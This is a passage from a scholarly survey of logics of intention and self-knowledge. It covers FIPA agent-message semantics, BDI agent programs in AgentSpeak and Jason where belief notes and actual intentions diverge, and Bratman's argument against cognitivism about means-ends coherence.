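2. By M2, a mutual intention includes each member's intention that φ and M-INT φ both hold. So each member i believes INTEND_i(φ ∧ M-INT φ).
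3. By accuracy, each member does intend φ ∧ M-INT φ.
4. By M2 in the other direction, the team has a mutual intention that φ.

Groups are therefore infallible about their intentions too. If all the members believe that they have a mutual intention, they have one, so C-INT φ is equivalent to C-BEL(M-INT φ) alone. Two smokers who sincerely promise each other to quit together, but neither of whom really intends to, would be a counterexample. The logic rules out this case because it rules out a single smoker who wrongly believes that he intends to quit.

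A team can have a mutual intention without a collective belief in it. In another of Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge's examples, someone has fallen through the ice and two strangers want to help. Both know that the rescue needs two people, but in the strong wind they can only see each other move, not talk. They may have a mutual intention, and each may even believe that they have it, but they cannot establish a collective belief. For such emergencies the paper offers an alternative notion, in which everyone also *intends* that the collective belief come about. This is enough for the rescuers to start acting as a team, although they still need the collective belief to coordinate heart massage with mouth-to-mouth breathing.

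### The language of the FIPA standard

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) is a non-profit association of companies and universities. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines 22 types of message that software agents can use to tell one another what they believe and intend.

The logic of FIPA's agent language comes from France Télécom. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted the company's agent language, ARCOL, for standardisation in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, and Sadek (2005), in *Artimis Rational Dialogue Agent Technology*, traces the formalism and semantics of FIPA's language to ARCOL. The logic is close to Cohen and Levesque's. It has operators for belief (which obeys KD45), choice, and uncertainty, which here means thinking something more likely than not. Intention is a persistent goal that makes the agent act. But Herzig and Lorini report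 that David Sadek found Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention too strong, because an agent may get what it intends by asking another agent to act. In FIPA's language, an agent can intend that another agent do something, and it usually pursues that intention by making a request.

FIPA states a "fundamental property" of the logic, that agents are perfectly in agreement with their own mental attitudes. It prints this schema as valid:

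φ ⇔ B_i φ, where φ is governed by a modal operator formalising a mental attitude of agent i.

FIPA writes B_i for BEL_i and I_i for INTEND_i. In the notation used here, one instance of its schema is INTEND_i φ ⇔ BEL_i(INTEND_i φ), which means that an agent intends φ if and only if it believes that it intends φ. Because belief obeys KD45, negative introspection follows: an agent that does not intend φ believes that it does not intend φ.

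This is a strong assumption for intention. FIPA leaves the exact definition of intention to a 1992 paper by Sadek. If the definition depends on what the agent will do, as Cohen and Levesque's does, the schema requires the agent to have foresight. Anna, who in April will lose interest in her Portuguese exam, could not believe in March that she intends to sit it.

### Inform and request

Each type of message has feasibility preconditions, which must hold for the sender to send it, and a rational effect, which is the sender's reason for sending it. Done(a) means that action a has just taken place. Four of the types show where intentions appear.

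| Message from i to j | Preconditions | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform φ | BEL_i φ, and i does not believe that j already has a view on φ. | BEL_j φ |
| request a | i believes that j is the agent of a, and ¬BEL_i(INTEND_j Done(a)). | Done(a) |
| agree to a | BEL_i(INTEND_i Done(a)), and i does not believe that j already has a view on whether i intends this. | BEL_j(INTEND_i Done(a)) |
| cancel a | ¬INTEND_i Done(a), and i believes that j thinks it at least likely that i intends this. | BEL_j(¬INTEND_i Done(a)) |

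To "have a view" on φ is to believe φ, to believe its negation, or to think one more likely than the other. If a has preconditions that concern i's state of mind, a request also requires that they hold.

In FIPA's example, one agent, the dispatcher, asks another, the carrier, to deliver a box. The dispatcher may send the request only if it does not believe that the carrier already intends to deliver the box. The schema cannot shorten this precondition, because the belief and the intention belong to different agents. If the dispatcher does not know that the carrier already intends to deliver the box, the precondition permits the request even though it is pointless.

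FIPA's annex on the formal model gives a different precondition, BEL_i(¬PG_j Done(a)), where PG_j stands for a persistent goal of j's. It requires the dispatcher to believe that the carrier has no such goal. Every intention is a persistent goal, so a sender that meets the annex's precondition also meets the one in the main text, but the converse fails. A dispatcher with no opinion about the carrier's goals may send its request under the main text's precondition but not under the annex's, even though FIPA describes the annex as adding no new information.

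An agent that intends to perform a communicative act also intends its rational effect. A separate property requires this intention, which is not among the preconditions of a request. Another property requires the hearer to believe that the sender intends the effect. When the carrier receives the request, it therefore believes that the dispatcher intends the box to be delivered. The dispatcher can't assume that the carrier will deliver it, since the carrier is independent and may be busy.

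### Messages about the sender's own intentions

The carrier replies that it agrees, with low priority. FIPA defines agreeing as informing the other agent that one intends to do the action. By the schema, the precondition BEL_i(INTEND_i Done(a)) reduces to INTEND_i Done(a), so an agent that sincerely agrees to do something intends to do it.

The dispatcher can reason in the same way. FIPA allows the receiver of an inform message to believe that the sender believes the content. So the dispatcher may believe that the carrier believes it intends to deliver the box, and by the schema the dispatcher must then believe that the carrier does intend to. This last step would fail if the carrier had reported rain, because the carrier could be sincere but wrong about the weather. Under FIPA, whether the receiver adopts the sender's belief depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability".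 When agents report their own intentions, the schema guarantees reliability, so the receiver only needs to trust the sender's sincerity.

Suppose the dispatcher now cancels. FIPA defines cancelling as disconfirming that one has the intention, and disconfirming any φ requires BEL_i ¬φ. Cancelling should therefore require BEL_i(¬INTEND_i Done(a)), but FIPA gives the precondition as ¬INTEND_i Done(a), without the belief. The omission is harmless given the schema, which makes the two equivalent, but they would differ for a fallible agent. A dispatcher that still had the intention but believed it did not would sincerely want to cancel, yet under FIPA's precondition it could not send the message.

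An error in the annex shows why it matters whose intention a belief is about. To illustrate nested attitudes, FIPA prints a formula that begins U_i B_j I_j, where U_i means that i thinks something more likely than not. It explains the formula as i's opinion that j probably thinks that *i* has a certain intention. As printed, j's belief is about j's own intention, so B_j is redundant. To match the explanation, the formula needs I_i in place of I_j, and then B_j cannot be left out.

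The schema only partly shortens longer chains. In the full theoretical version of inform, the preconditions include two infinite series of conditions about what i believes that j believes that i believes, and so on. In each series, every second condition contains an agent's belief about its own belief or lack of belief, such as B_i ¬B_i φ. Shortening this to ¬B_i φ makes the condition repeat the one before it. Infinitely many conditions still remain, because the schema cannot remove one agent's belief about the other's. FIPA supplies a short "operationalised" version instead.

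### What infallibility gains and what it costs

The equivalence shortens formulas and proofs. A chain of an agent's beliefs about its own intention reduces to the intention, and a team's collective intention reduces to a collective belief. The logics are also meant for agents that someone designs. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge say they do not aim at a psychologically sound theory of human motivation, and assume only that agents are logical reasoners. Counterexamples such as the smoker therefore have less force. It is reasonable to require a program to know its own intentions if its teammates will rely on its reports.

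In these logics, BEL_i(INTEND_i φ) ∧ ¬INTEND_i φ is a contradiction, so an agent cannot falsely believe that it intends φ. No agent with consistent beliefs can believe that another has made this mistake, and a designer who wants to prevent the mistake cannot use the logic to describe it.

These logics limit how agents can explain one another's conduct. Suppose Ben tells Ada that he intends to play, and then misses three rehearsals with poor excuses. Ada may conclude that he lied, that he changed his mind, or that he still intends to play and something keeps stopping him. She cannot conclude that he sincerely believed he intended to play but was wrong. If that is what happened, every explanation open to her is false, and she may wrongly conclude that he lied.

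Ben has the same difficulty when he tries to correct his mistake. An agent uses FIPA's failure message to report that it had an intention, tried to act on it, did not succeed and no longer has it. It could also use inform to report that it never had the intention to which it agreed. But by the schema, an agent that lacked the intention also lacked the belief that sincerity required, so reporting that it was wrong about its intention amounts to admitting that it lied when it agreed.

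### Checking conformance from outside

A standard that defines messages by states of mind is hard to enforce, even when agents are never wrong about their intentions. In 1998 Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge each objected that nobody can check compliance by looking at the messages. If a seller agrees to deliver fifty boxes of plums by Friday and no plums arrive, the seller broke FIPA's rule if it did not intend to deliver when it agreed, but not if it had the intention and later dropped it. The messages are the same in both cases. The equivalence between intending and believing that one intends does not help the buyer, who can observe neither the seller's intention nor its belief.

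Wooldridge's objection also applies to someone who has the seller's source code. To check the code against the standard, an inspector has to know which states of the program count as believing or intending something, and a logic of possible worlds does not identify those states. FIPA makes this harder by leaving the design open. An intention may be an explicit item in a BDI agent, or implicit in "the call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program. FIPA admits that its specification does not solve the problem of testing conformance, and leaves it to further work.

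Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A seller that agrees to deliver plums by Saturday owes the buyer that delivery, whether or not it intended to make it. On Saturday, anyone with the messages and the delivery records can check whether the seller kept its commitment.

For this to work, the content of the message has to change. With FIPA's agree, the sender reports that it intends to act. A commitment to the truth of that report would be as hard to check as the intention itself, so the seller has to commit to delivering instead. The smoker could make such a commitment as easily as anyone else, and being wrong about his own intentions would not excuse him from it.

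On Wednesday the buyer may want to know whether to order plums elsewhere. It knows from the commitment what the seller owes, but to predict what the seller will do, it needs some estimate of what the seller intends.

Defenders of mental states have several replies, one of which is that the logic is for designers. In their chapter *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish the language an agent uses in its own reasoning from the language a designer uses to specify and verify the agent. A designer who decides which data structures hold the agent's intentions can check the agent's program before releasing it. This answers Wooldridge's objection for that program, but an outsider still has to trust the designer.

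A related reply is to build agents that work directly from the logic. *ARTIMIS* (Sadek, Bretier and Panaget 1997) describes a dialogue system with a reasoning engine that interprets the axioms of rational behaviour, communication and cooperation. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* presents an extension that adds a belief base and a planner to JADE, a platform for software agents that otherwise takes no explicit account of what FIPA's messages mean. An inspector of such an agent at least knows where to look for a belief. But this does not help a buyer who deals with a stranger's agent over a network unless the stranger opens it to inspection.

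Others keep beliefs and intentions but simplify the rules. *A formal framework for the semantics of agent interactions* calls FIPA's semantics complicated and contentious, and proposes a simpler core for many of its messages, with separate axioms for social attitudes such as sincerity and trustworthiness. A separate sincerity axiom makes the receiver's assumption explicit but doesn't let the receiver check it. Labrou, Finin and Peng complain that the dispute over semantics has drawn attention away from practical problems that designers must solve before agents can communicate robustly.

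## A running agent program with separate stores for beliefs and intentions

Even with an agent's source code, one has to decide which parts of the program count as its beliefs and which as its intentions. Many BDI programs make this easy by keeping each kind of attitude in its own data structure. Rao explained in 1996 that designers had used data structures instead of the operators of a BDI logic mainly because reasoning in the logics was too complex. In such a program, an ordinary software fault can leave an entry about an intention among the beliefs after the intention has gone, or let an intention run without any entry about it.

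### The interpreter cycle

In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff describe a program with three stores, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of events. It repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It reads the event queue and lists the agent's options.
2. It selects some of the options and adds them to the intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it performs the action.
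4. It adds new events from outside to the queue.
5. It drops the desires and intentions that the agent has achieved or cannot achieve.

No step copies an intention into the belief store.

This version is idealised because it assumes that the stores contain all the logical consequences of their contents, which no procedure can compute. For a working system, Rao and Georgeff restrict beliefs to simple statements about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if". The programmer writes plans in advance, each with a triggering event and a precondition. An intention is a stack of plans, where each plan serves a subgoal of the plan below it.

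The 1991 logic had an axiom under which an agent that intends something also believes that it intends it. The working system has no mechanism for producing these beliefs. A programmer can add a statement such as "intending to land" to the belief store, but the interpreter handles it the same way as any other belief, like one about the wind.

### AgentSpeak and Jason

Rao designed the language AgentSpeak to capture the essentials of such systems, and the Jason platform runs an extended version of it. An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans, each of the form *event : context <- body*. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the event is the news of a concert, the context is that the agent likes the artist, and the body sets the goal of booking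 tickets.

When an event occurs, the interpreter finds the relevant plans, those written for that kind of event. It narrows them down to the applicable ones, whose contexts follow from the agent's beliefs, and picks one. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it was a subgoal of an existing intention, the plan goes on top of that intention's stack of plans. The interpreter then selects an intention and runs the next step of its top plan.

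A step in a plan can be an action, a goal or a change to the beliefs. The goal `!clean` makes the agent look for a plan to achieve `clean`, while `?clean` only tests whether `clean` is among its beliefs. The steps `+b` and `-b` add and delete the belief `b`. Vieira and colleagues call beliefs that a plan adds "mental notes". Each belief is labelled with its source, which is `self` for a mental note, `percept` for perception, or the name of an agent that supplied the information.

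### What it is for a program to intend something

Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, define belief, desire and intention in terms of the states that an AgentSpeak program passes through. The agent believes a statement if it follows from the belief base. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, adapt the earlier definition of intention to Jason. The agent intends φ if one of its stacks, active or suspended, contains a plan whose triggering event is the adoption of the goal φ. The agent desires φ if it intends φ or has adopted the goal φ but not yet found a plan for it.

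This answers Wooldridge's objection that nobody can say which states of a program are its intentions, but only for programs in this language. The definition is also narrower than the interpreter's use of the word "intention". If a robot's only plan is `+dirty : true <- mop`, adding the belief `dirty` creates a stack in its set of intentions, but the stack contains no goal, so under the definition the robot intends nothing.

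Bordini and Moreira use their definitions to check which of nine principles AgentSpeak satisfies. Rao and Georgeff had based these principles on Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which requires a rational agent's beliefs, desires and intentions to be consistent with one another but not complete. The agent desires everything it intends, because the definition of desire includes intention. It can intend `clean` without believing `clean`, because a stack can contain the goal when the belief base does not contain the statement. Whether its intentions and beliefs are consistent depends on how one interprets a missing belief, since the belief base cannot contain a negation in the syntax that Vieira and colleagues give. If the absence of `clean` counted as a belief that the floor is not clean, every robot that set out to clean a dirty floor would intend something it believed false.

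The definitions apply to the atomic statements of the language, and "the agent intends `clean`" is not one of these, so BEL(INTEND φ) has no ready-made counterpart. A programmer who wants one has to invent a predicate, such as `intending(clean)`, and make sure it is true when it should be.

### A belief that outlives the intention

Consider a cleaning robot with two plans, one for noticing dirt and one for cleaning:

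```
+dirty : true <- !clean.
+!clean : true <- +intending(clean); mop; -intending(clean).
```

In the cleaning plan, the robot adds a note that it intends to clean, then mops, then deletes the note. Suppose the robot notices dirt but its bucket is empty, so the mopping fails.

| Cycle | What the interpreter does | Belief base afterwards | Intentions afterwards | Intends `clean`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
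| Start | It receives the news of dirt from the sensors. | `dirty` | None | No |
| 1 | It adopts the dirt plan and runs `!clean`, which creates an event. | `dirty` | Dirt plan, suspended | No, only desires it |
| 2 | It puts the cleaning plan on the stack and runs `+intending(clean)`. | `dirty`, `intending(clean)` | Cleaning plan on dirt plan | Yes |
| 3 | It starts `mop`, learns that the action has failed, and creates the event `-!clean`. | `dirty`, `intending(clean)` | The same stack, suspended | Yes |
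| 4 | It finds no plan for `-!clean` and discards the event together with the stack. | `dirty`, `intending(clean)` | None | No |

Adding the note also creates an event, which the table omits because no plan responds to it. In cycle 4, the interpreter follows Jason's rule for failure, which drops the whole intention if the programmer has written no plan for the event `-!clean`, on the assumption that the robot should not try again. This rule does not change the belief base, and the step that would have deleted the note was in the discarded plan, so the robot now falsely believes that it intends to clean.

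The note can affect what the robot does. Suppose the programmer had given the dirt plan the context `not intending(clean)`, to stop a second spill from starting a second round of cleaning. Someone else mops the floor, and the next day there is fresh dirt. The note is still there, so the dirt plan is not applicable and the robot leaves the floor dirty. The programmer has made the same mistake as the smoker's doctor, by treating a record of an intention as proof of the intention.

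An obvious repair is a plan for the failure:

```
-!clean : true <- -intending(clean).
```

This works for the empty bucket, but an intention can also end without failing. A plan for a low battery might contain Jason's built-in action `.drop_intention(clean)`, which removes every intention to clean. According to the Jason documentation page *Class drop_intention*, "No event is produced," so the repair plan never runs and the note stays. The programmer also has to delete the note in the low-battery plan and in any plan that drops a larger goal, such as tidying the house, whose stack includes the cleaning.

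The robot can also acquire the belief that it intends to clean without ever having had the intention. Vieira and colleagues extend AgentSpeak with messages like those in KQML, an agent communication language. In KQML, a "tell" message is meant to change the receiver's beliefs and an "achieve" message its goals. If the owner sends `intending(clean)` as a "tell" and the robot accepts it, the belief base contains `intending(clean)` with the owner as its source. The robot then believes that it intends to clean, but it has no such intention and stays where it is. A plan can guard against this by requiring the source to be `self`, but the robot's own notes can still be out of date.

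### An intention without a belief

For the reverse case, the programmer removes both notes from the cleaning plan, leaving `+!clean : true <- mop`. This time the bucket is full, and mopping lasts until cycle 40.

| Cycle | What the interpreter does | Belief base afterwards | Intentions afterwards | Intends `clean`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It adopts the dirt plan and runs `!clean`. | `dirty` | Dirt plan, suspended | No, only desires it |
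| 2 | It puts the cleaning plan on the stack and starts `mop`. | `dirty` | Cleaning plan on dirt plan, suspended | Yes |
| 3–39 | It waits for the result. | `dirty` | The same stack, suspended | Yes |
| 40 | It learns that the mopping has succeeded and clears the finished plans. | `dirty`, until the sensors report again | None | No |

From cycle 2 until it finishes, the robot has an unnoticed intention. Unlike the woman who is settled on leaving her firm, who would deny her intention, the robot has no belief about its intention either way. AgentSpeak's `not` does not distinguish these cases, because the context `not intending(clean)` is true whenever the belief base lacks the note. New dirt in cycle 20 therefore starts another intention to clean while the robot is still mopping.

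The program with notes also has a gap of this kind, though a shorter one. In cycle 2, the interpreter puts the cleaning plan on the stack before it runs the step that adds the note. Both happen in the same cycle if the robot has only one intention, but if it has several, the interpreter may select others first, and the intention to clean goes unrecorded until the interpreter selects it.

### Asking the intentions directly

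A plan in Jason can also check the agent's intentions directly. The built-in test `.intend(clean)` is true if a plan for the goal `clean` appears in any of the agent's intentions, according to Jason's *Class intend*. It does not use the belief base. After cycle 4 of the first trace, the test goal `?intending(clean)` succeeds and `.intend(clean)` fails. While the robot without notes is mopping, `?intending(clean)` fails and `.intend(clean)` succeeds. Jason's *Class intention* describes an action that returns the contents of an intention's stack.

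The choice of design determines which axioms connect the intention with the belief about it:

| Design | Positive introspection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add the note before setting the goal, and never delete it. | Holds | Fails |
| Add the note once the cleaning plan is on the stack, and delete it while the plan is still there. | Fails | Holds |
| Keep no notes. | Fails | Holds |
| Count a positive answer from `.intend` as the belief. | Holds | Holds |

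Positive introspection requires a note whenever there is an intention, so the program must add the note before the intention and remove it afterwards. Accuracy requires the reverse order, because there must be an intention whenever there is a note. If the program adds the note and the intention in separate steps, no order satisfies both axioms. The first design in the table also depends on the programmer adding the note in every plan that sets the goal.

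The repaired robot follows the second design, provided that it deletes the note before any step that drops the intention and ignores notes from others. It satisfies accuracy because Jason keeps the failed cleaning plan in the stack, underneath the plan for `-!clean`, while the latter runs. By the definition, the robot therefore still intends to clean when it deletes the note. If the `-!clean` plan then sends the robot back to its dock, the robot counts as intending to clean for the whole journey. One could reasonably reply that the intention ended when the mopping failed. The note would then have remained for a few steps after the intention ended, and the design would not quite satisfy accuracy.

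Rao and Georgeff's working system has an optional procedure that could be used to update the notes automatically. At the end of each cycle, it reports changes in the intentions as events, and the designer chooses which changes to report. Rao and Georgeff use the procedure to model different kinds of commitment, but a plan could respond to each report by updating a note. The notes would then lag behind the intentions by at least part of a cycle, so both mismatches would still occur briefly.

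With `.intend` there is no lag, because there is no second record to update. Negative introspection also holds if a negative answer counts as the belief that the agent lacks the intention. As a result, intending collapses into believing that one intends. An agent that used `.intend` to answer questions about its intentions would meet FIPA's requirement that agents be right about their own attitudes.

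It is debatable whether the answer to `.intend(clean)` is a belief. In a plan's context, the query functions like a belief such as `dirty`, since both help determine what the robot does next. But the answer is not stored, so it cannot trigger a plan or be changed by telling the robot something. Someone who thinks a belief must be a separate state will say that the robot has reliable access to its intentions but no beliefs about them.

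The access is reliable only if the search covers every place where an intention can be. In Jason, an intention waits in a separate set while the robot carries out an action, and Bordini and Hübner had to add that set to the earlier definition. Under the old definition, a test for the intention to clean would have come out false while the robot was mopping. The documentation of `.intend` lists another place, for intentions that are waiting for something other than an action.

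### Beliefs that depend on intentions

Yoav Shoham suggested in 2009 that intention revision is a database management problem. A planner stores beliefs and intentions in a database, which must keep them consistent with each other. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) turns this view into a logic in which an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and the time at which the agent is to perform it. In the paper's example, a household robot called Bobby can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both.

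Bobby's strong beliefs cover the present facts, what each action requires and brings about, and which actions are possible together. They do not depend on its intentions. Its weak beliefs are what follows from the strong beliefs and the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, it weakly believes that it will buy food then and that it will be able to cook afterwards. The database is coherent if Bobby weakly believes that it can perform all its intended actions together.

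Because the weak beliefs are computed from the intentions, they cannot go out of date as the cleaning robot's note did. If Bobby drops the intention to buy food, it loses the beliefs that depended on that intention. But these beliefs are about actions, and the language has a formula do(a)_t for performing a at time t but no formula for intending to perform it, so BEL(INTEND φ) cannot be written.

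Bobby weakly believes that it will do whatever it intends, but it can also weakly believe that it will do something it does not intend, so an observer cannot reliably infer its intentions from its weak beliefs. Suppose that Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and that robbing a bank at time 1 is its only way to pay for both. As van Zee and colleagues point out, the database may then entail that Bobby will rob the bank, even if it strongly prefers not to. Bobby would then weakly believe that it will commit the robbery, although the robbery is not among its intentions. An observer who took this belief for a belief about Bobby's intentions would wrongly suspect that Bobby intends the robbery.

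A programmer could add a statement such as "Bobby intends to buy food" to the strong beliefs, but that would bring back the cleaning robot's problem. When the database accepts a new intention, it may change other intentions to make room, but it may not change the strong beliefs. The statement could then become false, and a coherence check would not reveal the error, because coherence concerns only whether the intended actions are possible together. Computing the statement afresh from the list of intentions would avoid this error, as it does with `.intend`.

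### A helper that reports its intentions

Grant, Kraus and Perlis, in *A Logic-Based Model of Intentions for Multi-Agent Subcontracting*, separate the language in which agents reason from a meta-language in which a designer describes them. The meta-language has predicates for an agent's beliefs, intentions and potential intentions, all with explicit times. A potential intention is a task that the agent has accepted but may not be able to do. For example, an owner asks an assistant called PAT at 14:30:00 to arrange transport to the airport for 17:00. PAT has the potential intention one second later. It intends to arrange the transport only once it or a helper intends each part of the task, which might be at 14:35:01. If the owner asks at 14:32 whether PAT intends to arrange the transport, the correct answer is no, although PAT is already working on it.

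Agents in this model can introspect their beliefs, but with a delay. If an agent believes something at time t, it believes at t + 1 that it believed it at t. In KD45, by contrast, an agent believes something exactly when it believes that it believes it. If the model's form of introspection also applied to intentions, the cleaning robot would come to believe that it had intended to clean in cycle 2. That belief would still be true after the plan failed, but the robot could not safely infer that it still had the intention. Agents in this model keep their beliefs by default, but they must recheck the conditions for each intention at every step.

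Grant and colleagues print about half of their 17 axioms about intention, and none of the printed axioms gives an agent a belief about its own intention. Under one of them, an agent that intends to do something for another agent immediately tells that agent so, and the receiver adds the report to its beliefs. The sender repeats the report at each moment while the intention lasts. PAT needs a current report from each helper to keep its own intention, so if a helper drops its part, that helper's reports stop and PAT's intention lapses one step later.

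Grant and colleagues intend a model in which a predicate is true only where the axioms require it. On the printed axioms alone, a helper that has agreed to search the web for flight times therefore has an intention to do so but no belief about that intention. PAT believes that the helper has the intention, because the helper has reported it.

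## Bratman's argument from false belief about one's own intention

The cleaning robot left a floor dirty because its belief base still contained a note that it intended to clean. A person can also mistakenly believe that she intends something, and Michael Bratman uses this possibility against a theory of practical rationality. According to the theory, someone who pursues an end but neglects the necessary means is irrational because her beliefs are incoherent. Bratman objects that her beliefs may be coherent if she falsely believes that she intends the means.

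### Intending the means to an end

Suppose Anna has accepted the job in Lisbon and intends to be there on Friday to sign the contract. She believes that she will be there only if she intends to buy a plane ticket, because nobody will buy one for her and she won't buy one by accident. The last seats will sell tonight, so she can't wait. But she does not intend to buy a ticket.

Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, calls the rule that Anna breaks means-ends coherence. Let q be the statement that she is in Lisbon on Friday, and t the statement that she buys a ticket. The rule is then:

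(INTEND q ∧ BEL(q → INTEND t)) → INTEND t

The rule forbids a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify which of them Anna must change. She can form the intention to buy a ticket, give up her intention to be in Lisbon on Friday, or stop believing that she has to intend to buy a ticket. This matters because an end may be bad. Wallace (2001) imagines people who decide at midnight, against their better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum, and who cleverly track down the one shop that will sell it. They would be irrational if they kept this end but made no effort to find a shop. Yet they may have no good reason to find one, since they would do better to give up the rum.

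The rule covers only means that the agent has to intend. To reach his 11 o'clock class, Wallace has to set off in his car by 10:30, and he knows that he will crush many acorns on the way. He should intend to set off in time, but the rule does not require him to intend to crush the acorns, because he will crush them whether or not he intends to.

### The cognitivist derivation

Cognitivism about practical reason is the view that some rules for intentions, such as means-ends coherence, derive from rules for beliefs. Its main attraction is economy. If the rules we already accept for belief can explain the rules for intention, we don't need separate ones, as Ratoff (2023) points out in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*. Many cognitivists start from the claim that whoever intends φ believes that φ will happen. Someone who intended to be in Lisbon on Friday and also intended not to be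 there would then have contradictory beliefs, which axiom D already forbids.

Brunero reconstructs a similar argument for means and ends, which he bases on the work of Kieran Setiya. Applied to Anna, it has these steps:

| Step | In symbols | In words | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INTEND q | Anna intends to be in Lisbon on Friday. | Assumption |
| 2 | BEL(q → INTEND t) | She believes that she will be there only if she intends to buy a ticket. | Assumption |
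| 3 | BEL q | She believes that she will be there. | INTEND φ → BEL φ |
| 4 | BEL(INTEND t) | She believes that she intends to buy a ticket. | Steps 2 and 3, axiom K |
| 5 | INTEND t | She intends to buy a ticket. | None yet |

If Anna lacks the belief in step 4, she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from her other beliefs. She can draw it now or give up one of the beliefs that lead to it. If she no longer believes that she will be in Lisbon, then by the principle behind step 3 she no longer intends to be there. So she can give up the end or the belief about the means, and means-ends coherence allows both. The remaining option under that rule is to intend to buy a ticket, but the rules of belief require only that she believe she intends to.

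### Coherent beliefs and no ticket

The missing justification for step 5 is accuracy, the axiom BEL(INTEND φ) → INTEND φ. Bratman objects that people can violate it. Suppose Anna reasons: "I'll be in Lisbon on Friday. I'd be there only if I intended to buy a ticket, so I must intend to buy one." She is satisfied with this and goes to pack. Her beliefs now cohere, but she still doesn't intend to buy a ticket. Wallace calls such a situation slightly comical, but he agrees that it still violates means-ends coherence.

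A small model shows that nothing in the derivation rules this out. The actual world is w. In world v, Anna buys a ticket and flies to Lisbon. In world x, she gets there with a ticket the firm sent her.

| World | Belief leads to | Intention leads to | q | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | v | v, x | False | False |
| v | v | v | True | True |
| x | x | x | True | False |

At w Anna intends to be in Lisbon, because q is true at v and x. She does not intend to buy a ticket, because t is false at x. Since v is the only world that fits her beliefs, she believes that she will be in Lisbon, that she will be there only if she intends to buy a ticket, and that she intends to buy one. The belief relation satisfies KD45, and both INTEND φ → BEL φ and positive introspection hold throughout the model. An agent can therefore reason perfectly, believe that she will do everything she intends, notice all her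 intentions and still break the rule.

The opposite mistake is also a problem. Suppose Anna intends to buy a ticket but believes that she does not. Perhaps she decided to buy it while half asleep last night and has forgotten. She complies with means-ends coherence, since she intends both the end and the means. But steps 1 to 4 still commit her to believing that she intends to buy a ticket, which contradicts her belief that she doesn't.

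Wallace thanks John Broome and a second reviewer for pressing this objection on him, and compares it with one Bratman made in a 1981 paper. Bratman returned to it in 2009, arguing against Setiya that the gap between steps 4 and 5 remains.

### Assuming less about belief

Step 3 is also open to dispute. In one of Brunero's examples, a man intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen on his porch, but he isn't sure that he will manage it. Cognitivists can again reply that he intends only to try. This saves the principle behind step 3 but undermines their explanation of why he should intend to bend his knees. He should intend this because he believes that he will lift the log only if he bends them. But he may know that he can *try* to lift it with straight legs, because he did so last time. If he intends only to try, he can fail to intend to bend his knees without neglecting anything he thinks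 necessary for what he intends.

Wallace avoids the problem by assuming only that people who intend to do something believe it is possible. Anna then believes that she can be in Lisbon on Friday, and that this is possible only if she intends to buy a ticket. If she is also "minimally self-aware", she believes that she does not intend to buy one. According to Wallace, these three beliefs are inconsistent.

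Brunero doubts that they are. Anna may believe only that she cannot combine being in Lisbon with not intending to buy a ticket. Similarly, Hank can go to Nashville, and he cannot go to Nashville without going to Tennessee, but none of this conflicts with his staying at home. Brunero therefore proposes an even weaker principle, that nobody intends what she believes she certainly won't do. Apart from the word "certainly", this is Singh's principle INTEND φ → ¬BEL ¬φ, and with it the derivation works:

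1. Suppose that Anna intends to be in Lisbon, INTEND q, and believes that this requires an intention to buy a ticket, BEL(q → INTEND t).
2. Suppose also that she does not intend to buy one: ¬INTEND t.
3. If she is self-aware, she believes that she does not: BEL(¬INTEND t).
4. By axiom K, she believes that she will not be in Lisbon: BEL ¬q.
5. By Singh's principle, she does not intend to be in Lisbon, which contradicts step 1.

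Bratman's objection applies to the self-awareness in step 3, which is negative introspection. If Anna wrongly believes that she intends to buy a ticket, she doesn't believe that she lacks the intention, so the derivation fails at that step.

Accuracy would not be enough to repair the argument. Suppose Anna has never asked herself whether she intends to buy a ticket and has no opinion about whether she will reach Lisbon. She has no false belief about her intentions and has not ruled out being in Lisbon, so she can satisfy both accuracy and Singh's principle while breaking the rule. With the stronger principle INTEND φ → BEL φ, accuracy is enough to complete the argument. A cognitivist who relies on Singh's weaker principle must therefore assume that people know more about their own intentions than accuracy requires.

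### Is the mistake irrational?

Wallace replies that intentions are normally accessible to consciousness. A person may be momentarily distracted or forgetful, but she can work out what she intends with a little reflection, so she can be rationally criticized for getting it wrong. He also doubts that anyone could hold a false belief about their own intentions for long. If Anna went on sincerely believing that she intended to buy a ticket, the belief would begin to shape her deliberation as an intention does. She would compare flights and check her bank balance, and it would become hard to deny that she had the intention.

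Whether such a belief has this effect must depend on the person. The smoker has believed for years that he intends to quit, and he still buys cigarettes by the carton. Anna's belief might even prevent her from forming the intention, because someone who thinks she has already settled a question has no reason to settle it again. Even if her belief eventually produces the intention, the belief is false until then.

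The charge of irrationality is also harder to support than Wallace suggests. Brunero points out that falsely believing one has an intention need not conflict with any of one's other attitudes. Even if Anna could discover her mistake by reflecting, she would be careless rather than incoherent, and sometimes reflection would not help. Suppose she decided last night to buy a ticket, but for once the decision did not produce an intention. When she reflects, she remembers the decision and becomes more confident that she intends to buy one. Wallace's reply therefore adds a requirement that beliefs be accurate, which some reasonable people fail to meet.

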